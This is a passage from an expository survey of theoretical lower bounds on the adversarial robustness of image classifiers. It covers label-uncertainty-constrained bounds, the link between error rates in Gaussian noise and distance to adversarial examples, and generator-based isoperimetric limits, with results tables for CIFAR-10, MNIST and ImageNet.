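The hypothetical classifier could also fail an ordinary robustness test, regardless of its error set, if allowed perturbations could make images of different classes identical. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) looked for such overlap by comparing images from different classes. In the ℓ∞ norm, overlap forced no error at the usual budgets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the forced error became positive only above a budget of 0.2, about six times the usual 8/255. The calculation covers only the images in the sample, and a larger sample could contain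 closer pairs.

A more serious objection is that a set such as "images in which one pixel is very dark" looks nothing like the set of images a trained network misclassifies. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit on robustness must account for the labels, which none of these searches does.

On MNIST, at least one trained network does better than an earlier supposed limit. The provably stable network of Melis and colleagues errs on 1.15% of the test digits, and its robust error is at most 6.02%. The best set that the box search found at a budget of 0.3 also had a 1.15% share, but it grew to 7.24%. Any real classifier with a proven maximum on its robust error gives an upper bound on the lowest robust error possible at its error rate, at least for the images tested. The network's bound of 6.02% is still more than three times the 1.75%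 that the half-space reached.

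## Whether real error sets resemble the best possible ones

The dataset measurements allow a classifier's errors to be exactly the darkest 5% of images, but no learning algorithm is likely to produce such a classifier. Trained classifiers tend to fail on images that are hard to label, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, and these errors might lie closer to typical images. A bound that considered only realistic error sets could therefore imply a higher minimum adversarial risk and explain more of the failures in robustness tests.

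Xiao Zhang and David Evans, who had both worked on the half-space measurements, raised this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. They pointed out that the concentration function h does not depend on labels. Randomly reassigning every label in CIFAR-10 would make the task hopeless but leave h unchanged.

Their example has two equally common classes, each Gaussian with spread σ, and the correct label depends on which side of the midpoint an input lies. They prove that the slowest-expanding error set is a half-space at the outer end of one class, as far as possible from the boundary between the two classes. Even a nearest-neighbour rule would label those inputs correctly.

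Suppose the class centres are 4σ apart, the error rate is 1% and the ℓ2 budget is σ. If the errors are at the outer end of one class, the adversarial risk is 7.3%. If the classifier's boundary is instead 0.18σ too far to one side, the error rate is still 1%, but the adversarial risk is 18%.

### Measuring how ambiguous an error set is

To find ambiguous images, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It contains more than 511,000 judgments, or about 51 per image, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). If a share p of people chose an image's assigned label and a share q chose the most popular alternative, the image's label uncertainty is

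1 − p + q.

An image's label uncertainty is one minus the difference between the share of people who chose its assigned label and the share who chose the most popular other label. If 80% of people call a picture a cat, 15% call it a dog and the assigned label is "cat", the label uncertainty is 0.35. If the assigned label is "dog", it is 1.65. A score of 0 means everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 means the assigned label is tied for most popular, and 2 means everyone chose the same other label. The label uncertainty of an error set is the average over its images.

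More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper also counts some 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 exceed 0.7.)

Zhang and Evans then trained networks of five designs and examined their errors after every five passes through the training data. As a network became more accurate, the label uncertainty of its remaining errors rose above that of randomly chosen images. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern. For the leading robust networks on RobustBench at the time, label uncertainty averaged between 0.17 and 0.23 on the errors and less than 0.1 on the whole test set.

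This supports the objection, but the difference is modest. If the average is at most 0.23, at most a third of the errors are on images that score 0.7 or higher. On the rest, the assigned label leads the next-highest label by more than 30 percentage points. The robust networks therefore err mostly on images that people usually label correctly.

### The constrained problem

Zhang and Evans restrict the minimum that defines h(α, ε) to sets whose label uncertainty is at least a threshold γ. By the same argument as before, the restricted minimum is the lowest adversarial risk possible for any classifier whose error rate is at least α and whose error set meets this threshold. At γ = 0 it equals h(α, ε). Raising γ removes candidate sets, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise.

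They set γ to 0.17, the low end of the range for robust networks. To find slowly expanding sets, they adapted the union-of-balls search of Mahloujifar and colleagues, using cubes instead of balls for the ℓ∞ norm. Before choosing each new ball, their version discards every candidate whose newly covered images have an average label uncertainty below 0.17.

Only the test images have human judgments, so Zhang and Evans searched for sets using 5,000 of them and measured those sets on the other 5,000. The table gives their averages over five repetitions for a target error rate of 5%. Each pair of figures gives the share of held-out images in the set, then the share in its expansion. The robustness limit is 100% minus the second share.

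| Budget | No constraint | Robustness limit | Label uncertainty at least 0.17 | Robustness limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 4.50% → 6.14% | 93.86% | 5.06% → 7.39% | 92.61% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 4.76% → 7.64% | 92.36% | 4.85% → 9.02% | 90.98% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 5.30% → 12.11% | 87.89% | 4.79% → 16.17% | 83.83% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 5.41% → 6.49% | 93.51% | 5.36% → 8.30% | 91.70% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 6.00% → 7.78% | 92.22% | 5.32% → 12.25% | 87.75% |
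| ℓ2 1.5 | 5.67% → 8.18% | 91.82% | 5.69% → 17.13% | 82.87% |

The constraint has the most effect at large budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, it doubles the size of the expanded set. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it adds only 1.4 percentage points, and the constrained result varied by about one point between repetitions.

Like the earlier ceilings, these figures can overstate the true minimum. The search requires each ball to reach the threshold, although the problem requires only that the whole set reach it. The search also leaves out half-spaces, which did better without the constraint. At 16/255, the half-space of Prescott and colleagues grew to only 7.34%, while the unconstrained cubes here grew to 12.11%.

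The sample is also small for this purpose. Zhang and Evans prove that label uncertainty measured on a sample is close to the true value, but the guarantee weakens as the error set shrinks. With 5,000 images, the standard error of a 5% share is about 0.3 percentage points. Even if the search measured every share that accurately and the human judgments were perfect, the theorem would allow the label uncertainty to be off by about 0.26, which is more than the threshold.

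### How much of the adversarial risk it accounts for

The best robust network in Zhang and Evans's comparison at 8/255 had an error rate of about 8% and a robust accuracy of 66%. At that error rate, they estimate that the robustness limit is about 90% without the constraint and about 82% with it.

The network's robust error of 34% then divides into four parts. About eight points are ordinary errors on clean images. The unconstrained limit adds two points, the constraint adds another eight, and the remaining 16 are unexplained. The constrained limit thus accounts for at most 10 of the 26 points that attacks add to the error rate, so most of the increase must have another cause. Without the constraint, 24 points would be unexplained.

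The result is similar for the leading ℓ2 network on RobustBench today. Attacks add 10.6 points to its 4.46% error rate. The constrained set in the table starts at 5.36% and grows to 8.30%, so the constrained limit explains at most 3.8 of those points (8.30 − 4.46).

The leading ℓ∞ network has an error rate of 6.32%. Interpolating linearly between the constrained results at about 5% and 8% error puts its ceiling near 13%, which would explain roughly a third of the 20 points that attacks add. Both comparisons assume that these newer networks' errors still have a label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For standard networks, almost all of the risk remains unexplained.

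Zhang suggests in *ICLR 2022*, a blog post about the paper, that uncertain inputs "may explain more fundamentally" than concentration why robust networks are vulnerable. Another experiment by Zhang and Evans shows that little of the risk falls on the uncertain images themselves. They let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% on all the images to 90.3% on the rest, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. By these figures, the excluded images accounted for about 0.8 of the network's 10.3 points of clean error and only about 1.7 of its 40.5 points of robust error.

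This experiment doesn't refute Zhang's suggestion, because a clear photograph could still be close to an ambiguous image that nobody has photographed. But it means that removing the ambiguous photographs from the test set would barely reduce the measured vulnerability.

### The choice of constraint

The threshold applies to an average, so it does not exclude strange error sets. If very dark images are about as easy to label as other images, with an average score of 0.1, an error set of 92% very dark images and 8% ambiguous images that score 1.0 would meet the threshold. A learning algorithm is also unlikely to produce a classifier with that error set.

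A stricter constraint would raise the forced risk but explain less. If the error set had to be exactly that of a particular network, the minimum adversarial risk would equal the network's own, and the limit would match its robustness perfectly without explaining it. Zhang and Evans treat the closeness of their limit to the best robust accuracy as a sign that the limit is more accurate. This is weak evidence, because any constraint taken from trained networks tends to bring the limit closer to those networks' robustness.

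The constraint also narrows the theorem from all classifiers with a given error rate to those whose errors are sufficiently ambiguous. The evidence that trained networks belong to this group comes from measuring them, and the limit would not apply to a future network with the same error rate but less ambiguous errors. But errors became more ambiguous as the networks in the experiment became more accurate, so improving accuracy seems unlikely to be an easy way to avoid the limit.

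Extending the method to other datasets would require many more human judgments. The ImageNet validation set would need more than 2.5 million, at 51 per image. To avoid collecting these, Zhang and Evans tried confident learning, which uses a trained model's predicted probabilities to find images that are probably mislabelled. Over 30% of the images it flagged in CIFAR-10 had a human label uncertainty of zero, and more than 75% had one below 0.5, so a model's predictions are a poor guide to which images people find ambiguous.

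### Other restrictions on the error set

Ambiguous labels can also limit robustness, without any assumption about a classifier's errors. Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier when some inputs could have more than one label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains that requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood blurs the distribution, so the classes overlap more and the unavoidable error grows.

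*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates this effect for Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It puts the Bayes error on the two datasets at 3.1% to 5.2% and the unavoidable robust error at 25.0% to 32.7%. The CIFAR-10 estimate is hard to reconcile with attacks on the leading network, which find a robust error of only 26.29% at four times the budget. It also conflicts with a sample of CIFAR-10 images in which the classes do not overlap below a budget of 0.2. The attacks could miss errors and the sample could miss overlaps, but the estimate may simply be too high.

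*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on how label probabilities change near the true boundary. If the more likely label switches twice within a short interval, a classifier that gives one answer throughout is wrong on part of the interval, while a classifier that follows the switches has boundaries that an adversary can exploit. Balancing these two risks gives the rate at which the unavoidable risk grows with the adversary's budget, but not the size of that risk for a particular dataset.

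Other work restricts how the classifier fits its training data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, consider classifiers that reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. They cover the inputs with balls whose radius is half the perturbation budget, so any two points in the same ball are within the budget of each other. With enough training data, balls that hold much of the distribution will each contain a mislabelled training point, which puts every input in those balls within the budget of a wrong answer. The adversarial risk is then at least one quarter.

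By their rough estimate, however, the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images for MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. They also prove that no general theorem can avoid needing enormous training sets, because some classifiers on a high-dimensional sphere can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. Any explanation for real networks must therefore use more information about the data or about how networks learn. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes reduced robustness less than the same number of random ones.

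The number of parameters in a network is another possible restriction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that fit noisy training labels better than any classifier in the same family can predict new ones. They prove that the average distance from an input to the decision boundary has an upper limit that rises with the number of parameters, p. A large average distance requires p to be on the order of the number of training images times the number of values per image, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

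This theorem also assumes concentrated inputs, so it has the same difficulty with images. For correlated Gaussian data, the limit is proportional to the spread in the widest direction. We take that spread to be 8, as in the earlier model of CIFAR-10, set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, and assume training error is five percentage points below the family's best true error. The limit for a network with as many parameters as training images is then 480. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are only about 20 apart in that model, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

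Another question is what a learning algorithm can find in a reasonable time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) compares a learned classifier with the best one that has few inputs near its decision boundary. It describes an earlier algorithm that makes this kind of guarantee for half-spaces, on data with equal spread in every direction. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), where d is the number of input values and ε is the allowed loss of accuracy. For a loss of five percentage points, the exponent is around 400 before constants and logarithms. The guarantee is about what is learnable in principle, and it assumes data unlike photographs.

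Finally, errors may lie near most inputs because of the network's architecture. Daniely (2025) proves in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* that a network with random weights usually changes its answer within a short distance of any given input. The proof uses concentration of measure on the set of rotations and assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed. Rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new random weights for the first layer, so each answer is about equally common among the rotated inputs. An isoperimetric inequality then implies that almost all of these rotated inputs are close to one that gets a different answer.

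For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and units that respond symmetrically to positive and negative signals, the theorem guarantees at least a 50% chance that the classification changes within a distance of 12% of the input's length. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, this ℓ2 distance is about 3.3, more than six times the usual limit of 0.5. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, which are no better than guessing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier at higher resolution on every architecture they tried, but they leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

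## Errors in random noise

The bounds are weak for photographs mainly because photographs vary so much along a few directions. Random noise avoids this problem because it can be given equal spread in every direction. If we make many copies of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and add to every pixel value an independent draw from a normal distribution with spread σ, the copies form a Gaussian cloud around the photograph. The exact Gaussian formula then applies to them, with the noise level σ as the spread.

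Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied classifiers on noisy copies of an image, assuming that the noise doesn't change the correct label. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the copies at noise level σ, then at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At a noise level of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, an error rate of 1% gives a radius of 0.23, less than half of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. At least 99.6% of the copies are within the full budget of an error. In the correlated-pixel model of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the same error rate guarantees this for only 1.2% of pictures.

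The ℓ∞ bound is still weak. At a budget of 8/255, the same 1% error rate forces a risk of only 2.2%.

### From noisy copies to the clean image

Robustness tests start from the clean photograph, but the theorem describes a typical noisy copy, which is far from the original. With 3,072 pixel values and a noise level of 0.1, the distance is about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54.

If the classifier's decision boundary is flat, the same formula also gives the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and that part has spread σ however many pixels there are. It exceeds 2.33σ in 1% of copies, so an error rate of 1% means the boundary is 2.33σ away, or 0.23 in the example. In an image with only three pixel values, a typical copy would be about 0.17 from the original, closer than the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a typical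 copy is 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error is.

This step can fail if the boundary is not flat. Suppose the classifier is correct within 5.71 of the photograph and wrong everywhere else. About 1% of the copies are farther away, so the error rate is again 1%. Half of the copies are within about 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph is 5.71 from the nearest error.

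Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary curves gently enough, a random change usually has to be about √n times as long as the shortest change that alters the classification, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 0.23 from the boundary, their condition requires a radius of curvature above 3,500, although two unrelated pictures are only about 20 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their estimates matched the results for the networks they tested.

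In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed only that the boundary fits between two parallel planes near the image, which allows for the kinks in a real network's boundary. They also showed how much the ℓ∞ distance depends on the boundary's direction. Consider two flat boundaries that are both 0.23 away in the ℓ2 norm and so produce the same error rate in noise. If the first depends on a single value, an adversary has to change that value by 59 grey levels to cross it. If the second faces a random direction, changing every value by about 1.3 levels is enough.

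### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested the relation on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with standard training, one with adversarial training and one trained on noisy images. The other two were ImageNet networks, one with standard training and one trained on noisy images.

For each clean test image, the noise level was set so that the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The nearest error was then searched for by following the network's gradient, up to a distance of 1 from the image. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be at 2.33 times that noise level, and for most images the distance was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

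Individual images can depart from the formula much more. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at a noise level of 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to the nearest such error, and a search for that class found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be across it.

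The second experiment tested the theorem itself, without assuming flatness. Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran a 200-step gradient search from every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were close to the isoperimetric limit. The search can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. Still, the result suggests that these networks are nearly as robust on noisy images as their error rates on those images allow.

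Paiton and colleagues found that the distance from a clean CIFAR-10 picture to the nearest error could differ greatly between networks with similar error rates. Measuring the error rate in noise removes much of this discrepancy. Adversarial training increased both the noise level at which the CIFAR-10 network reached 1% error and the distance to the nearest error. Training on noise affected that noise level more and the distance less.

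Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had only made errors harder to find by gradient search. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, as one would expect if they had not moved the decision boundary.

### A robust network that fails in noise

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues is an exception to the pattern. It resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 far better than a standard network, but it is less accurate on noisy images. At a noise level of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the standard network. With "pepper" noise, which overwrites random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the standard network.

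The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes most changes of up to 0.3. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes about one in 20 black or white pixels past mid-grey, so rounding reverses roughly 37 of a digit's 784 pixels. Rounding also makes the decision boundary far from flat, so a high error rate in noise no longer implies an error near the clean digit. The theorem about noisy copies still holds for this network.

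### Which error rate matters

The objection that the bounds are vacuous does not apply to these clouds, because the calculation uses the error rate in noise, which is much higher than the clean error rate. For each noise level, the table gives the error rate at which the theorem puts half of the copies within 0.5 of an error, alongside the error rates of CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at that level.

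| Noise level σ | Typical distance of a copy from the original | Error rate needed | Average error rate on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 5.2% |
| 0.075 | 4.2 | 10⁻¹¹ | 9.6% |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.04% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% | 37.8% |

The theorem applies to each photograph separately, so the average error rate doesn't determine how many photographs it gives a guarantee for. A network could get every noisy copy of some photographs wrong and every copy of the others right, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about the others. At a noise level of 0.15, an average of 22.5% implies that at least 22% of the test images are above the required rate, but the actual share could be higher.

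Ford and colleagues report how the error rate varied across images for one network, trained and tested at a noise level of 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. For each of these images, the theorem implies that half of the noisy copies lie within 0.31 of an error.

A larger distance would require almost perfect accuracy in noise. Even at a noise level of 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before errors could typically be more than 5 away. Training on noise doesn't bring the error rate close to this. At a noise level of 0.15, the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% accurate on its training images but only 77.5% accurate on test images.

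For clean photographs, however, if the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error are two measurements of the same thing. One can predict the distance from the error rate, but one can equally say that the network fails in noise because its boundary is close. Ford and colleagues show that adversarial examples are not surprising given the errors in noise, but they do not explain why networks make those errors.

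### Networks that withstand large random changes

Other experiments seem to contradict this close connection. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found networks that fail under small adversarial changes but withstand much larger random ones. They trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for every pair of classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. For each image, they looked for the smallest change in the direction of the gradient that fooled the network, then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times that size.

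The table gives their results on test images. The CIFAR-10 column gives medians over a representative set of class pairs. The shares cover only the images on which the chosen change worked, and the random changes count as successful on an image if at least one of the 2,000 caused an error.

| Test | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen change succeeds | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
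| Random changes, up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | not tested | not tested |
| Random changes, up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Random changes, up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues. If the boundary is flat, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest successful change to cause errors in 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 167 times as long for an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times as long, where the flat-boundary relation predicts almost no errors.

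They also proved a limit on how often such noise can succeed. If a flat boundary is at distance d and the random changes come from a ball of radius δd, the share that cross the boundary is at most

½(1 − 1/δ²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 values, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for changes five times as long and one in ten million for changes ten times as long. With 150,528 values, it is about 10⁻³²⁹ even for changes ten times as long.

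The CIFAR-10 networks failed in noise far more often than the limit allows. At ten times the length, 2,000 random changes should have found an error for at most 0.02% of images, but they found one for 40.6%. The boundaries may not be flat, or the search may have missed nearer errors, since it tried only one direction per image. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that errors in noise are too rare for the relation to hold.

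Sutton and colleagues emphasize the margin, the gap between typical images and the boundary. If the total length of the noise is fixed, its spread in any one direction shrinks as the number of pixels grows, so random tests eventually stop finding the boundary even when the margin is small. Ford and colleagues instead fix the spread per pixel, so the total length grows with the number of pixels.

An adversary can exploit this difference even with a limited choice of directions. Fawzi and colleagues showed that, when the boundary is nearly flat, restricting the adversary to a random 1% of the directions makes the shortest change that causes an error only about ten times as long.

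The evidence on noise training is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to adversarial changes. Sutton and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value during training, and the average successful attack became shorter in all nine class pairs they reported. For aeroplanes and automobiles, it fell from 1.25 to 0.69 on test images. Their search gives only an upper limit on each distance, so the attacks may have become shorter because the gradient pointed more accurately towards the nearest error, not because errors were closer. Much stronger noise lengthened the attacks, but it also reduced accuracy, which may have removed the most fragile images from the average.

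### How rare an unseen error could be

If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 0.3%. At a noise level of 0.1, an error rate of three in ten million is enough to put half of the copies within 0.5 of an error. Ruling out that rate would require testing about ten million copies of the photograph without finding an error.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, developed a way to measure much lower rates. Their method works in stages:

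1. Draw random copies and score each one by how close the network is to giving a wrong answer.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, duplicate them, and move each duplicate at random without letting its score fall below the cut-off.
3. Repeat until some copies are errors, then multiply the shares kept at each stage to get the error rate.

The researchers already knew that 172 of the safety properties could fail for a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The staged method found failures for all 172, while ordinary random sampling found none for eight of them, even with ten billion samples. The two methods also agreed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks wherever errors were common enough to compare them.

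For MNIST networks, Webb and colleagues stopped the method once the estimated error rate fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused errors at that rate, half of the noisy copies of a digit would still be within 2.2 of an error, closer than they typically are to the original digit, which is 2.8 away. They used uniform noise, so this figure doesn't apply directly to their networks, but it illustrates that a very low error rate doesn't guarantee that errors are far away.

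Webb and colleagues also warn that an adversary might find errors that no noise test would reveal, because they lie in a set of probability zero. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) makes the same distinction in general terms, between average-case robustness, which is the probability that noise leaves the network's answer unchanged, and adversarial robustness, which depends only on whether that probability is below one.

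### Tests on newer networks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy in noise with accuracy under attack for 229 networks, including vision transformers, a newer design than the networks in the earlier experiments. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most the stated amount. The noise columns cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

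| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Correct in noise up to 0.03 | Correct in noise up to 0.12 | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 98.46% | 99.30% | 88.07% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Large, adversarial | 87.85% | 99.07% | 97.46% | 43.05% |

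Adversarial training improved accuracy in strong noise, as Ford and colleagues had found. Noise training did not improve accuracy under attack, but that accuracy can stay the same even if a network's errors move somewhat farther from the images, as long as they all remain within the attack's budget.

The standard transformer's 88% accuracy in strong noise and 0% accuracy under attack are consistent with a flat decision boundary. If the boundary faces a random direction, an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can reach it from a Euclidean distance of about 1.4. Uniform noise of up to 0.12 has a standard deviation of 0.07, so the boundary could be 20 standard deviations away and still be within the adversary's reach. The error rate in noise would then be about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, so even perfect accuracy in any feasible noise test would not establish robustness at this budget.

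*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied the width of a narrow layer inside vision transformers. Narrowing the layer reduced accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 77.2% to 50.2%, and also reduced clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack was near zero at every width and had little room to fall, so the results separate robustness to corruption from robustness to attack less clearly than they appear to.

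In some models, the two kinds of robustness diverge as the number of dimensions grows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this for linear regression on Gaussian data, where the error added by requiring resistance to most random changes vanishes, but the error added by requiring resistance to every change does not.

The two experiments on newer networks support a connection between adversarial training and accuracy in noise. Neither repeated the direct test, which compares the noise level that causes 1% error on each image with the distance to the nearest error, so they don't show how closely current networks follow the flat-boundary formula.

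## Bounds that use class sizes instead of error rates

All the bounds so far depend on an error rate, measured on clean photographs or noisy copies, so they give no guarantee for a classifier that makes no errors. A second group of theorems applies isoperimetry to the regions of inputs that a classifier assigns to each class. If no class has more than half of the probability, the inputs outside any one region have at least half, however accurate the classifier is. A set that large expands quickly into the remaining region.

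For Gaussian data with spread σ and two equally likely classes, at least half of all inputs lie within 0.67σ of the boundary between the classes. With ten equal classes the distance is 0.36σ, and with 1,000 it is 0.20σ, because smaller regions have less interior. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, the bound based on error rate guarantees that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error. The distances based on class sizes are three to twelve times shorter, and they hold even for a perfect classifier.

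The drawback is that these theorems count any change of prediction as an adversarial example, even if the image has moved into another true class and the new prediction is correct. Suppose a program sorts people by whether they are above or below the median height, and heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm. Half of all people are within 4.7 cm of the median, so changing their height by 4.7 cm is enough to change the program's answer, and the new answer is correct.

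### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a program that, like BigGAN, turns a list of d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture. In the simplest case, a step of length s in those numbers changes the picture by at most Ls, where the constant L is small for a smooth generator.

1. Sort the lists of numbers by the label that the classifier gives to the resulting picture. If class i receives a share pᵢ of the pictures, the lists outside class i have probability 1 − pᵢ.
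2. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the lists within s of that outside set have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + s), where aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting the outside set itself leaves at least Φ(aᵢ + s) − Φ(aᵢ) inside class i but within s of another class.
3. A step of length η/L in the numbers changes the picture by at most η. Adding up the classes, the share of pictures within η of a different label is at least

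Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)].

For two equal classes, a flat boundary in the space of Gaussian numbers can attain this bound exactly. Other boundaries can put far more points close to the other class. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a d-dimensional checkerboard with squares of side 1, whose two colours are the classes. When d is 100, at least 63% of the lists of Gaussian numbers are within 0.01 of the other colour, while the general bound for two classes guarantees only 0.8%.

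The correlated-pixel model of CIFAR-10 is a generator of this kind, with L equal to σ_max, the spread in the widest direction. If σ_max is 8 and a classifier divides the model's pictures into ten equal classes, half of the pictures are within 2.9 of a different label. The earlier bound, based on a 5% error rate, guaranteed an error only within 13.2. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the theorem implies that at least 10.5% of pictures are within reach of a new label. This is almost the same as the 10.6 percentage points that attacks add to the error rate of the leading ℓ2 network on RobustBench.

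The match is probably a coincidence. With σ_max at 2.9, its lowest possible value for CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 27%, well above the 15.03% of images on which attacks make that network fail. Also, any division of a Gaussian cloud into ten classes must put boundaries through regions full of images, whereas CIFAR-10 images of different classes appear to be well separated.

### The limits for house numbers and CIFAR-10

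To get numbers for more realistic pictures, Fawzi and colleagues trained one DCGAN generator on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10, each with 100 Gaussian inputs. They estimated each generator's smoothness by searching near 100 random inputs for the largest change in the picture. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the pictures, as a fraction of the typical length of a picture (the Euclidean length of its list of pixel values). The last column allows only changes that lead to other pictures the generator can produce.

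| Dataset and network | Error rate | Theoretical limit | Measured, any change | Measured, generated pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.36 | 0.0039 | 0.033 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.10 | 0.00020 | 0.0059 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.0083 |

A CIFAR-10 image with the spread assumed earlier has a Euclidean norm of about 31, so the limit of 0.10 of the norm is a change of about 3.1, six times the usual budget. The adversarially trained network is 50 times more fragile than the limit requires, and the standard network is 500 times more fragile. If the search for the largest change missed a larger one, the true limits are higher and the gaps are wider.

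Most of the theorem's slack comes from converting steps in the Gaussian numbers into changes to the picture. When measured in the Gaussian numbers, the networks' robustness came within a factor of 2.4 to 6.4 of the limit. The smoothness condition has to allow for the directions in which the picture changes fastest, and a classifier's boundary may lie in other directions.

The standard CIFAR-10 network is also about 30 times more fragile to arbitrary changes than to changes that produce another generated picture. The theorem doesn't require a gap that large, because Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be modified so that a successful arbitrary change must be at least half as long as the shortest successful change between generated pictures. The modified classifier finds the generated picture nearest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that picture.

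The bound is weaker for real photographs than for images generated by a DCGAN. If changing each generated image by δ on average would turn the generated collection into the real one, the upper limit on the average distance to a new label rises by δ. For the result to matter at a perturbation budget of 0.5, the generator would have to imitate real photographs closely enough that δ is well below 0.5.

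### Pictures between two classes

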